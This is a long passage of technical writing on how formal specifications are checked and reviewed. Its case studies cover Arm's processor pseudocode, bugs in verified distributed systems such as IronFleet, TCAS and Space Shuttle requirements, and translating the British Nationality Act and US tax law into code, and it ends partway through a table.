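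Together the two manuals had more than 6,000 pages. They contained 1,570 instruction encodings, 772 system registers, and these amounts of "pseudocode", an informal programming language that Arm used to describe what each instruction does:

| Specification | Published lines | Lines added to make it run |
|---|---|---|
| v8-A | 40,461 | 3,200 |
| v8-M | 9,898 | 4,990 |

A person reading 100 lines an hour for four hours a day would need about 126 working days to read the published pseudocode once. The estimate excludes the English text, which contained information found nowhere else. For example, only English passages scattered through the manual described the basic cycle in which the processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves to the next.

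Nobody had run the pseudocode before, and the team changed about 12% of its lines just to correct syntax and type errors. Few of these would have confused a human reader. Reid then tested the specification in four ways:

| Method | What it involved | What it exposed in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's own conformance tests | over 11,000 programs for 64-bit v8-A and 3,500 for v8-M | a conflict between the English text and the pseudocode |
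| Random instruction sequences | the same sequences on the specification and on Arm's simulator | an error in an instruction that reports a memory location's security permissions |
| Tracing the flow of information | a search for secret data that could reach insecure code | errors in the text, and possible attacks that the designers had not considered |
| Comparison with processor designs | an automatic search for short instruction sequences on which they differ | no errors in the published text, but one misunderstanding of it |

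The conformance tests for 64-bit v8-A alone ran more than 2.5 billion instructions. The v8-M specification passed all the tests Reid used, and v8-A passed at least 98% in every category. However, he left out the tests for debugging features and for several processors working together, which made up just under half of the total.

Even this large test suite had gaps. When Reid recorded which lines of the specification the tests reached, he found a floating-point test that produced +0.0 but never −0.0, so one branch of the rounding rules had not run. Measuring coverage takes little effort, and Arm's test developers adopted it. It shows which parts of a specification the tests haven't run, but it can't reveal a missing rule.

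Of the four methods, only checking information flow exposed faults in what the designers intended as well as in what they had written. The other three compared the specification with tests, simulators or processors that were meant to follow the same design.

### Summary properties for a long specification

Reid (2017) points out in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* that an executable specification describes what the processor does, but is much less useful for showing what it must never do. Reid gives the example of a company that tests whether every existing instruction that uses a protected register first checks that the program has permission. The next year, somebody adds a new instruction and forgets the check. All the old tests still pass, because none of them uses the new instruction.

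Reid's solution was to write short properties that cover every instruction at once, much as the integrity theorem does for seL4. He took many of them from the English text of the manual. One concerns "lockup", a state in which the processor stops because of a fault that it has no way to report:

> if the processor leaves lockup, then there was a reset, a switch to debugging, or an exception

Here, an exception is an event, such as an interrupt, that makes the processor suspend its current work. A hardware designer can judge this sentence without reading the 10,000 lines behind it.

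Reid wrote 38 properties that must hold at all times and 23 about what may happen in a single step. A program translated the specification into a logical formula of about 500,000 lines and searched for counterexamples. With the optional security features off, it proved that all 38 in the first group held when the processor started. It also proved that 36 of them, and 21 of the 23 single-step properties, held for every step that began in a state where all 38 were true. Of the remaining four, one failed and the search ran out of time on three. Reid therefore treats the method as a way to find bugs and does not claim that it guarantees the properties.

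*Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) reports that this exposed twelve bugs in a specification that had already been tested extensively. Two of them affected security, and Arm fixed all twelve. The comparison with testing is a little unfair, because the most serious bug was in a configuration that had received few tests. In that configuration the processor should never have treated a memory access as secure, but in one case it did.

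Several failures came from errors in the English text or in Reid's reading of it. One rule had been true of the previous version, and nobody had updated it. Another gave a value for the "program counter", the register that holds the address of the current instruction, but meant the value a debugger sees, which differs by four. Such problems are hard to find by reading, because each sentence looks reasonable by itself.

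The CHERI project adds hardware protection against memory errors to processors. According to the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, its researchers have tested the formal specification and also produced machine-checked proofs that the design has particular security properties.

### Mistakes that a test run repeats

Campbell's proof guarantees that his interpreter follows the rules, even when a rule is wrong. A run can expose a wrong rule only if the program gets stuck or somebody knows from another source what the result should be. For C, decades of test programs and several independent compilers provided that source. A bank that specifies a new transfer system may have nothing comparable. If the person who counted uncleared cheques as available money also writes the expected results, the test will pass when the specification wrongly allows the £1,500 transfer. The bank should get the expected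 results from somebody in payments who has not seen the specification.

Sources that look independent may also have influenced each other. In the conflict that Reid found at Arm, the simulator followed the English text, while a conformance test had originally followed the pseudocode. Somebody had noticed the disagreement and changed the test to match the simulator. When Reid asked the processor's designers, they said that the pseudocode was right. The English text, the simulator and the altered test were all wrong, so a majority vote among the four sources would have chosen the wrong answer.

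Specifications that leave choices open cause a different problem, because an interpreter that follows one choice doesn't test the others. If somebody made seL4's abstract scheduler executable by always selecting the most urgent thread, it could pass every test without anyone noticing that the specification also allows the kernel to stay idle. Leroy's interpreter can try every order in which C might evaluate an expression, and Campbell reports that this is surprisingly practical. Trying every possibility is much less practical for the instructions that Arm labels "unpredictable", which may change registers, jump elsewhere in the program or trigger exceptions. Reid found it very hard to write useful tests for these instructions because the specification allows them to do almost anything.

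## Finding what a short specification leaves out: distributed systems

Nobody could read 40,000 lines of Arm's pseudocode and be sure of noticing what was missing, but a short specification can also leave out something important. The main specification for IronRSL, one of two systems that Microsoft Research verified in its IronFleet project, is 85 lines long, and its developers considered it easy to inspect. Outside researchers later showed that it lacked a requirement many applications depend on.

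IronRSL is a distributed system, a group of computers that cooperate by sending messages over a network. Messages can get lost, arrive late or arrive twice, and any computer can crash. Some errors appear only when several of these events occur in a particular order, so tests easily miss them.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems. IronFleet and Verdi run copies of an application on several machines, so that it keeps working when some of them fail. Chapar stores data on several machines and guarantees "causal consistency", which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs:

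| System | Size in lines | In the specification | In the verification tools | Where verified code meets the outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

None of the bugs were in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the machines in agreement. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that verification worked for the parts it covered.

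The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long. Eleven of the bugs came from wrong interface assumptions, which are assumptions about the unverified parts or surroundings that a verified part interacts with. Chapar's algorithms, for example, required a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. In one test, a client set a value to "NA" and then to "Request", and a second client read "Request" and stored a reply. The network then delivered the "NA" message again, and Chapar overwrote the newer value with it. A third client could then see the reply but not the request that had caused it.

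Verdi also relied on a false assumption about its disk. If the server could not open its saved data after a restart, it ran as though there were none. A temporary shortage of memory could therefore make it answer as if its earlier work had never happened. A network or systems programmer could probably reject either assumption within a minute, but only if somebody had written it down, as the seL4 team did for its own.

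The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program report success whenever the prover crashed. The developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash, so every program passed, including programs that asserted something false. A review team can guard against this by running its tools on a false statement and checking that they reject it.

### The requirement that 85 lines left out

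Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, in *IronFleet*, give the sizes of everything that people have to trust in IronRSL and in IronKV, a system that spreads stored data over several machines:

| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| What IronRSL does | 85 |
| What IronKV does | 34 |
| What must eventually happen, such as a reply | 473 |
| Interface to the network and operating system | 591 |
| Shared libraries and links between the parts | 217 |
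| Total | 1,400 |

The programs themselves have 5,114 lines and the proofs 39,253. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read IronRSL's 85 lines in under an hour and all 1,400 in two or three days. In outline, the 85 lines require this:

> the system gives the same outputs as a single machine that carries out the requests one at a time

This sounds complete. But suppose the application is a counter, and a client sends the request "add 1". The reply gets lost, so the client sends the request again. The servers now have two copies of one request, and there are two ways to handle them:

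| Event | Counter with a duplicate check | Counter without one |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| The request arrives | 1 | 1 |
| The same request arrives again | 1 | 2 |

A single machine could behave either way, so the specification allows both. IronRSL's code did check for duplicates, but nothing required it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the check, and the system still passed verification. It passed against all of the trusted text, so a reviewer would not have found the requirement in the other 1,300 lines either.

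For a bank, the same gap could turn one £100 transfer into two. The theorem about the bank's transfers would not rule this out, because the total stays the same and the second transfer can still stay within the overdraft limit.

The IronFleet team had addressed a different omission. A system that never replies can't give a wrong reply, so the team also proved that IronRSL eventually replies under certain conditions. One condition is that the client keeps sending its request. A client that relies on this guarantee will therefore send duplicates, but the specification doesn't require the system to ignore them.

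When Fonseca and colleagues reported the problem, the developers confirmed it but said it was a limit they already knew about, not a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability, which, as they understood the term, doesn't require each request to take effect only once. They also pointed out that the application could remove duplicates itself. They then added a comment to the code explaining the limit.

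Other experts use the term "linearizability" differently. In *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, Lee, Park and colleagues make operations linearizable by ensuring that each takes effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues count the lack of this guarantee as a bug because applications generally expect it and can give wrong results without it.

The developers' position is reasonable for people who know exactly what the specification covers, but the gap is dangerous for everyone else, whichever definition is right. A reviewer who sees "linearizability" may assume it includes protection against duplicates, much as a reader of the sorting specification may assume they know what "permutation" means. Fonseca and colleagues write that they did not notice at first that the protection was missing, even though they were looking for such problems. A one-sentence comment would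 have helped them more than a shorter specification.

### A check that could never fail

The specification error in Chapar was of another kind, because the requirement was there but had no effect. Chapar's developers also verified small client programs. In one of them, a client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client does the following, in simplified form:

```
post = get(Post)
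if post = "Uploaded" then
    photo = get(Photo)
    if post = "" then report a fault
```

The last line should test `photo`, to catch cases where the post is visible but the photo is not. Instead it tests `post`, and the program only reaches that line if `post` is "Uploaded". The check can therefore never fail, and the client would pass verification even if Chapar showed posts without their photos. No other check in the program covered this, and the developers agreed to correct it.

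A careful reader has a better chance of finding this error than the one in IronRSL, because the specification contains a wrong word. But people miss such errors in important code. Goldweber and colleagues describe a flaw in a financial program from Notional that would have let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the program's specification was true of any behaviour, so verification had not exposed the flaw. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, three audits had also missed it, and the person who reported it received a million dollars.

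### Breaking the code on purpose

Negative testing means putting faults into a system on purpose to see whether the specification rejects them. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this for IronFleet:

1. A developer chooses some functions and the largest number of changes to make in each.
2. The tool disables code at random. It can change part of a condition, stop the program from updating a data structure, or remove a whole statement.
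3. The verifier checks the changed system.
4. If the system still passes, a person looks at what the disabled code did and decides whether the specification should have required it.

A pass is a warning sign but doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the disabled code may, for example, only have made the program faster. A failure is not conclusive either, because the changed program may still meet the specification but need a different proof.

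The tool could rediscover the missing requirement in IronRSL. Fonseca and colleagues applied it to three functions that handle requests, and it needed 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to disable the duplicate check while still passing verification. The averages vary so much partly because IronFleet describes its behaviour at two levels, the protocol and the code. Changing only one makes them disagree, so verification fails unless the tool happens to make matching changes to both.

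The number of attempts needed can grow quickly with the number of matching changes. If the tool has a 1 in 20 chance of making each change correctly, it needs 20 attempts on average for one change, 400 for two and 8,000 for three. These figures happen to be close to the real ones, though Fonseca and colleagues don't say how many changes each function needed.

Each attempt also takes time. Hawblitzel and colleagues report that verifying everything one file at a time took about six hours, but developers rarely waited more than six to eight minutes when many machines worked in parallel. At that speed, 8,015 consecutive attempts would take 33 to 45 days. Many would probably fail sooner, and a team could run several at once. But Fonseca and colleagues already knew what was missing and which functions to choose. Without that knowledge, a random search on a larger system would be impractical, so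 developers should direct the search at functions whose purpose they can state, such as "ignore repeated requests".

Negative testing works better on small programs. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 programs in Dafny, the language of IronFleet. A manual check of some of the changed programs that still passed verification revealed five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

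Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, go further by producing evidence that anyone can check. To show that a specification is weak, their tool supplies a second program that also meets it and an input on which that program and the original give different results. One specification was for a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. It required only that the answer not be negative, so a function that always returns 0 also meets it, but for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462.

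To show that a specification is strong, the tool proves that the specification allows only one result for each input. Together the two methods settled 91% of 3,910 cases automatically. People had already labelled 218 of the specifications as strong or weak by hand. They mislabelled 20, and 19 of those were weak specifications they had called strong. Kaufman and colleagues found the same bias towards approval among Python programmers.

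A specification that is strong in this sense can still be wrong, since it can require exactly one incorrect answer. A specification may also be weak on purpose, as with seL4's open scheduling rule.

Goldweber and colleagues' tool makes small changes to the specification instead of the code, discards those that only weaken the specification, and checks whether the original program still passes. If it does, the program does something that the original specification didn't require. There are usually fewer changes to try than with code, because the specification is shorter. Of the 61 changes the tool flagged, they judged 13 to be false alarms. But small changes to existing text may not reveal a requirement that is missing altogether. For example, a correct sorting program failed all 50 changed versions of a faulty one-line specification, so the tool gave no warning.

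A much simpler check would have caught the sorting mistake. It flags specifications where the required output doesn't depend on the input or where part of the output is unrestricted, and it doesn't need a proof or even a program. Goldweber and colleagues ran it on six real verified systems and found five errors by following up its warnings. Two were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where a function could meet the specification for encrypting a message by returning a single zero byte for every message. A review team should run a check like this before anyone starts reading the specification.

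### Proving that an unwanted result is possible

Fonseca and colleagues also tested IronRSL's specification without changing any code. They combined it with the specification of the small counter application that came with IronFleet. A single client request should raise the counter by one, but they proved that the counter could reach any value, because IronRSL's specification lets the system carry out the same request any number of times.

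This is the reverse of seL4's integrity proof, because it shows that a specification allows something bad. The counter made the problem much easier to recognise, because anyone can see that adding 1 to 0 should not give 5, while few people can say offhand whether a definition of linearizability covers duplicates.

For the same reason, MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* recommend verifying applications on top of a specification. Anyone trying to prove that a data store built on IronRSL worked properly would have had trouble without the missing requirement. But few people could have tried. MIT's *Verification* (2026) lists the lack of verified client libraries among IronFleet's limitations and says it is unclear how to use an IronFleet system inside a larger verified one.

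Small proofs about particular cases often take little work. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of them for versions of five short specifications, and the verifier completed 70% of them without help. The others needed fewer than two extra lines of proof on average. For larger systems, a full set took up to several days. In one protocol for reaching agreement among computers when some may be dishonest, such proofs revealed three errors in the description of what a dishonest computer can do. One error gave it too little freedom and the other two gave it too much. The main proof had passed because the errors largely cancelled out.

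Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people who did not write the specification should write these tests. Those people still have to think of the right cases, and the list of assumptions is a good place to start. IronFleet assumes that the network may delay, lose or duplicate messages. A reviewer could write down what a client should see in each case. If a request is duplicated, the client should see the same result as if the request had arrived once, and an attempt to prove this from the 85 lines would have failed.

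## Reviewing requirements with engineers: aircraft and spacecraft

A network engineer might well have asked what IronRSL does with a repeated request, but only after reading enough of the specification to see that it didn't cover that case. Aircraft projects have this problem on a larger scale. Pilots, avionics engineers and safety specialists can tell whether a requirement is right, but few of them read formal logic.

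Aerospace requirements usually start as English text with tables, flowcharts and pseudocode. Someone translates them into a formal notation, tools check the translation for contradictions, and engineers judge whether it describes the system they want. Any of these steps can expose errors, and published cases differ in which step exposed the most.

### A notation that pilots could read

TCAS II is a device that warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. In *Requirements specification for process-control systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) describe how they wrote the device's requirements in a formal language, RSML. Before that, engineers had worked from about 300 pages of low-level pseudocode and some English text. A committee from industry and government had begun a new specification in English, while Leveson's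 group wrote a formal one as an experiment. The committee abandoned its own version and adopted the formal one.

The reviewers included staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration, aircraft and equipment manufacturers, airline representatives and pilots. Most were not software engineers. The first draft stated conditions as logical formulas, one of which combined ten comparisons inside nested brackets. The reviewers told the researchers to find another notation. Replacing parts of the formulas with English phrases didn't help much, because the logic was just as complicated. The researchers then tried tables, and after a ten-minute introduction the reviewers quickly found errors in the tables. The researchers also found errors in their formulas while looking for a better notation.

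One of these tables concerns how TCAS classifies other aircraft. There are four classes, which from most to least dangerous are threat, potential threat, proximate (nearby) traffic and other traffic. In English, the rule for moving an aircraft from the highest class straight to the lowest is roughly this:

> A threat becomes other traffic if it is on the ground. It also becomes other traffic if it stops reporting its altitude, unless its bearing and range are both valid and it meets the conditions for a potential threat or proximate traffic.

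As a table, with simplified names, the rule looks like this:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude reports lost | T | T | T | · |
| Bearing valid | F | · | T | · |
| Range valid | · | F | T | · |
| Meets conditions for proximate traffic | · | · | F | · |
| Meets conditions for potential threat | · | · | F | · |
| On the ground | · | · | · | T |

Each numbered column describes one situation in which the rule applies. T means that the condition must be true, F that it must be false, and a dot that it doesn't matter. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* give the same rule as a formula, here with shorter names. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

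```
other traffic  =     (lost ∧ ¬bearing)
                  ∨  (lost ∧ ¬range)
                  ∨  (lost ∧ bearing ∧ range ∧ ¬proximate ∧ ¬potential)
                  ∨  ground
```

The table takes up more space than the formula, partly because of the dots. But Leveson's group found that the dots helped experts notice omissions by making them consider whether each condition really didn't matter. The formula leaves out conditions that don't matter, so nothing prompts the reader to think about them.

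The whole document runs to over 400 pages, and its index lists more than 500 names. Its diagrams show about 100 states on five pages, although Leveson and colleagues estimate that the system itself has at least 10⁴⁰. To make lookup easier, each name appears with the page number of its definition. Constants appear as labeled numbers, so readers can see that the minimum separation is 300 feet without turning to another page.

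The group at first hid as much detail as possible at each level of the description. This made conditions that referred to hidden states very hard to understand, so most of the final version has only two levels. Showing related states in groups seemed to help, though when Zimmerman and colleagues tested students on a specification with such groups, half misread it.

This is good evidence that engineers will review a long formal document and find real errors in it. It doesn't show how many errors they missed, because Leveson and colleagues give no count of errors or hours and had no comparison group. They suggest that a notation close to engineers' own way of thinking helps them find errors, but say this explanation still needs to be tested in experiments. They also admit that readers had trouble working out the overall order of events from the document.

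The reviewers also had no record of the reasons for decisions made over some 15 years of development, and no notation could supply one. They therefore could not always tell whether a detail in the pseudocode was a requirement or an accident of programming. Independent verifiers compared the formal version with the pseudocode and found many differences that led to no change, because they were only peculiarities of the pseudocode. Teams that expect to formalize their requirements later should record why they made each decision.

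### Checking tables for gaps and conflicts

Tables also make some mechanical checks easy to understand. A set of rules is complete if it covers every case, and consistent if no two rules give different results for the same case. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe a technique that automatically checks for missing cases, conflicting rules, type errors and circular definitions.

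Suppose TCAS had these two additional rules for a threat that stops reporting its altitude:

| Condition | Becomes potential threat | Becomes proximate traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude reports lost | T | T |
| Bearing valid | T | T |
| Range valid | T | T |
| Meets conditions for proximate traffic | · | T |
| Meets conditions for potential threat | T | F |
| On the ground | F | F |

Once the altitude reports are lost, the other five conditions can each be true or false, which gives 32 cases. A program can try them all and confirm that the rules for other traffic, potential threats and proximate traffic together give exactly one new class in each case.

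If someone had forgotten column 2 of the first table, an airborne threat with a valid bearing but no valid range would have no new class. The completeness check would report the four cases in which this happens. If they had instead forgotten to require that a potential threat not be on the ground, a parked aircraft could count as both other traffic and a potential threat. The consistency check would report two such cases.

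Some reports are false alarms. If one row of a table contains the condition x − y > 1200 and another contains x > y + 1200, the two conditions are always both true or both false. A checker that can't do the arithmetic may report a gap for the case where one is true and the other is false. Engineers have to work through these impossible cases to find the real gaps, and if there are many, they may stop reading the reports carefully.

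The checks also don't show whether the rules are sensible. If somebody swapped the headings "potential threat" and "proximate traffic" in the second table, the rules would still be complete and consistent. A program also can't determine whether an aircraft on a collision course should drop to the lowest class when its altitude and bearing are missing. TCAS can't choose between a climb and a descent without the other aircraft's altitude, but a pilot might still want a warning. The checks cover only the conditions in the table, so they can't detect that an important condition is missing.

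An "otherwise" rule makes the completeness check even less informative. Ending any set of rules with "otherwise, change nothing" makes it complete, even if the author forgot half the cases. Reviewers should therefore ask for a list of the cases each "otherwise" covers and decide whether doing nothing is right for them.

### Complete, consistent and still contradictory

In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, Anderson, Beame and colleagues used a model checker to examine about 30% of a preliminary 400-page version of the TCAS specification. A model checker searches the states a model can reach and, if a property fails, produces a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

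The researchers looked at a function that calculates the target rate of climb or descent that TCAS displays to the pilot. It has eight cases, and the last is "otherwise, keep the previous value", so the function is complete. The model checker first reported that some of the other cases overlapped, but this was a false alarm caused by a simplification in the model. After the researchers corrected the model, the check found no conflicts.

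They then checked whether the target agreed with the instruction to the pilot. An instruction to climb should come with a target of at least 1,500 feet a minute upwards. The model checker found a sequence in which it did not:

1. Another aircraft comes too close, and TCAS tells the pilot to descend.
2. TCAS works out that a faster descent is necessary and sets the target to 2,500 feet a minute downwards.
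3. The situation changes and TCAS tells the pilot to climb, but the target is still downwards, at 1,500 feet a minute or more.

The last step used a rule for cancelling a faster descent. Whoever wrote it apparently assumed that an ordinary descent would follow and did not consider a change to a climb. A pilot would recognise the contradiction at once in the cockpit, but a reviewer would have to follow several rules through three steps to find it on paper.

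A separate TCAS document stated that the device must never tell a pilot to descend faster when the aircraft is less than 1,450 feet above the ground. Anderson and colleagues checked this and found another error, a > where there should have been a <, which meant that the ban lasted for only one step. The version they examined dates from March 1993, four months after Leveson and colleagues reported that this part of the specification had been through independent verification, so the error either survived that verification or entered the text afterwards. Anderson and colleagues had no access to later versions, so they could not tell whether either error remained.

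Each check took less than seven minutes on a workstation of the time. The searches could find these errors because the researchers had requirements, such as the height limit in the other document, to compare with the rules. As with seL4, people had to think of the right short properties first.

### Finding errors by writing the formal version

The NASA team that formalized a change to the Space Shuttle's navigation software found most of the errors before running any tools. The change let the Shuttle use GPS, and its requirements filled more than 1,000 pages of English, pseudocode, tables and flowcharts. The team translated about 110 of those pages into 3,254 lines, including comments and blank lines, in the language of PVS, a proof assistant (Di Vito and Roberts, 1996, *Using Formal Methods to Assist in the Requirements Analysis*).

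The team wrote versions for three successive drafts of the requirements over four months. It submitted its findings to the same inspections as the Shuttle's ordinary requirements analysts, who assigned each one a severity:

| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Engineers could not implement the requirement | 1 |
| The requirement did not reflect its author's intent | 10 |
| Supporting material was incorrect or confusing | 65 |
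| The documentation needed a minor change | 10 |
| Total | 86 |

Of the 86 problems, 72 were inconsistencies in interfaces, such as an input missing from a table or a variable with different names in different places. The team found most of the problems while preparing or writing the formal text. They found some more through automatic type checking and did not attempt any proofs.

Writing the formal version exposes gaps because it forces the writer to answer questions that pseudocode leaves open. For example, the pseudocode might contain this rule:

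```
if the GPS data are good then
    position = reported position
    usable   = true
```

In the team's formal version, each output is a function of the inputs, so it needs a value in every case:

```
position  =  if the GPS data are good then reported position else ?
usable    =  if the GPS data are good then true              else ?
```

The writer has to replace the question marks with a value. In the Shuttle's software, a variable keeps its old value unless an instruction changes it, so `usable` stays true if the data were good a moment ago and are now bad. Di Vito and Roberts report that requirements authors often left a value open on purpose because it didn't matter, but occasionally did so by mistake, particularly with flags like `usable`.

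This exercise can also make the model differ from the system. Where the requirements didn't give a value, the team often wrote in a default, such as a position of zero, although the real software would keep the previous value. The default is harmless if nothing uses it. But a reviewer who reads only the formal version might mistake it for a requirement, so the writer should mark every value that the original text didn't supply.

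The formal work found some errors earlier than the ordinary process would have. According to an analysis of 28 of the team's findings, done after the first inspection, conventional methods would have exposed only four of them by then. Later inspections would certainly have caught many of the others. Di Vito and Roberts also acknowledge that simpler techniques could have found many of the problems. A project with thousands of interface variables should probably check their names and types automatically before anyone formalizes the requirements, so that people have more time for the harder problems.

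The Shuttle's requirements analysts and others on the program learned to interpret the specifications without becoming PVS users. Di Vito and Roberts recommend training and an expert on the team, because some analysts may struggle with the mathematical logic. They don't report staff hours or any test of how well these readers understood the specifications. At 100 lines an hour, reading the final text once would take about 33 hours. But writing the specifications exposed most of the errors, so a team that only reads a finished formal version may miss much of the benefit.

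The team did suggest some short properties to prove later. One was that two successive positions chosen by the GPS software should never be further apart than the Shuttle could have travelled in the time between them. A navigation engineer could judge this property and suggest the right distance.

### Leaving engineers with their own diagrams

The TCAS and Shuttle teams both had to write a formal version by hand. Many avionics engineers draw their designs as block diagrams in tools such as Simulink. According to *ADGS-2100 Adaptive Display and Guidance System Window Manager Analysis*, such tools have become popular largely because they can generate code from the diagrams. Miller (2009) describes software from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota that automatically translates these diagrams for model checkers and proof assistants. Engineers can keep reviewing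 the diagrams they already use, and few people need to read the formal version.

The best published figures concern the window manager of the ADGS-2100, which controls what appears on a set of cockpit displays. Its model had 16,117 blocks in 4,295 subsystems. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) reports that the company checked 573 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design. In one case the model checker took five seconds to find a sequence of events that broke a property. The paper also describes how the company used the same model checker on the mode logic of a flight control system.

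Rockwell Collins concluded that practising engineers will use model checking if the tools hide the formal methods. But the translator then becomes part of the trusted base. If it gives a block a different meaning from the one in the generated code, the model checker may pass a design that behaves incorrectly in the aircraft. For diagrams without an exact definition, the company advised using the meaning that the implementation already gives them.

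As with seL4's proofs, the search could not expose a fault that the design and the properties shared, so somebody still had to decide whether the 573 properties were right. One reader working at the pace of Kaufman and colleagues' Python programmers, about two minutes per property, would need 19 hours to read them all once, and those programmers' mistakes suggest that once would not be enough. Rockwell Collins also reported that no errors had turned up while the window manager was in use, but, like seL4's record, this is little evidence that the requirements were right.

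NASA's requirements tool FRET also hides formal notation from engineers. They write each requirement as a sentence in restricted English, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. Engineers still have to know what the sentences mean, and Henkel and colleagues found that nearly everyone misunderstood one phrase in a similar language. FRET also provides diagrams and a simulator, so engineers can try an example and may notice such a mistake.

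### What aviation standards require

Regulators generally accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a basis for approving aircraft software. It applies whether the requirements are in English or in a formal language. A project has to check, among other things, that its software requirements:

- satisfy the requirements for the whole system, and can be traced to them
- are accurate, unambiguous and consistent
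- are specific enough to verify
- use accurate algorithms.

For the two most critical levels of software, someone other than the author must check that the requirements are accurate and agree with the system requirements.

DO-178C also has a rule for derived requirements, which are software requirements that don't come directly from the system requirements. The project has to explain why each one exists and pass it to the people who assess the system's safety. This rule is useful for formal specifications because the writer often has to supply details that nobody asked for. If the project adopted a default position of zero, that would be a derived requirement, and "otherwise, keep the previous value" might be one too.

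DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets projects use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests to meet some of the standard's objectives, such as consistency. To do so, they have to show that the notation has an exact mathematical meaning and that the analysis never reports a property as true when it may be false. They also have to state and justify their assumptions. If they translated a requirement into formal notation, they have to show by review or analysis that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the original, meaning that whenever the formal statement is true, the original requirement is satisfied too.

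The TCAS height limit shows how hard that can be, even for one line. The English requirement was that TCAS must never tell a pilot to descend faster below 1,450 feet above the ground. Anderson and colleagues checked a formula that was roughly this:

> always: (altimeter status is valid ∧ measured height ≤ 1450) → no instruction to descend faster

The formula replaces the aircraft's height in the English sentence with the altimeter's reading. The TCAS specification describes several ways the altimeter can fail. In one, it sends a wrong height, perhaps the same maximum value over and over, while reporting that it is working properly. An aircraft could then be at 1,000 feet while the measured height is far above 1,450, and the formula would allow TCAS to tell the pilot to descend faster. The formula also requires nothing when the altimeter reports a fault.

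Anderson and colleagues were testing a method, not certifying an aircraft, so the formula was reasonable for their purpose. A project relying on the formula under DO-333 would have to add and justify the assumption that the altimeter is correct whenever it reports a valid status. It would also need a separate requirement for when the altimeter reports a fault. A logician could point out that the formula and the sentence differ, but an engineer who knows how often altimeters give wrong readings while reporting a valid status would have to decide whether the assumption is acceptable.

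## Reviewing rules with lawyers: tax and benefits law as code

Engineers can correct an aircraft requirement that describes unsafe behaviour, but programmers who turn a tax law into code can't change the law. Their program has to give the result the law requires, even if it seems unwise, and only a court can settle what unclear wording means.

Formalizing a statute means rewriting its provisions as exact conditions and calculations that a computer can apply to a particular person or company. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) treats this as an instance of the general specification problem in computer science, since the programmer has to capture both the letter and the intent of the law. The seL4 team could prove that its C code followed the abstract specification because both were formal, but a statute is written in ordinary language, so reviewers have no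 formal specification to compare the code with. They have only the statute's wording, records of past cases, and other people's readings.

### Interpreting the British Nationality Act

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an early attempt to write law as code. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into logical rules without expert legal help. The full translation has about 500 rules, but only about 150 of them fitted on the group's small computers.

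Sadri and her colleagues had to decide several things that the act leaves open. A child born in the UK is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there, but the act doesn't specify when the child becomes one. They assumed it happens at birth. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of such a parent "unless the contrary is shown". Strictly, this child should also be a citizen from birth, but the date of birth may be unknown, so they used the date the child was found. They also noticed that if the parents turn up later and neither of them qualifies, the child should presumably lose citizenship, but the act has no provision for this.

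The words "unless the contrary is shown" were also easy to translate wrongly. The group used Prolog, a programming language that treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. If a child's parents are unknown, Prolog can't prove that either of them qualifies, so a simple translation concludes that neither does, counts this as proof of the contrary, and refuses citizenship to the children the provision is meant to protect. A lawyer who tested the program on such a child would notice the problem at once, but might well miss it when reading the rule.

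Sergot and colleagues accept that they could not prove that their translation was correct. A program can be derived rigorously from a specification, but they write that "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

### Putting the code beside the law

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed with lawyers for turning law into code. It reports that in French agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed description of the law in ordinary language, and programmers turn that into code, often without looking at the statute. According to interviews at one agency, the descriptions were often too vague, so the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers.

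A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph directly below it. A lawyer can therefore check one paragraph at a time without searching a separate program for the matching code.

Catala also follows the order in which laws are usually written, with the general rule first and the exceptions later. For example, under section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home pay no tax on some of the profit if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Two of its paragraphs limit the tax-free amount. In simplified form, they become:

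```
(b)(1)      limit = $250,000

(b)(2)(A)   exception:
            if a married couple files jointly and meets the conditions
            then limit = $500,000
```

Suppose the profit is $400,000:

| Seller | What applies | Limit | Taxable profit |
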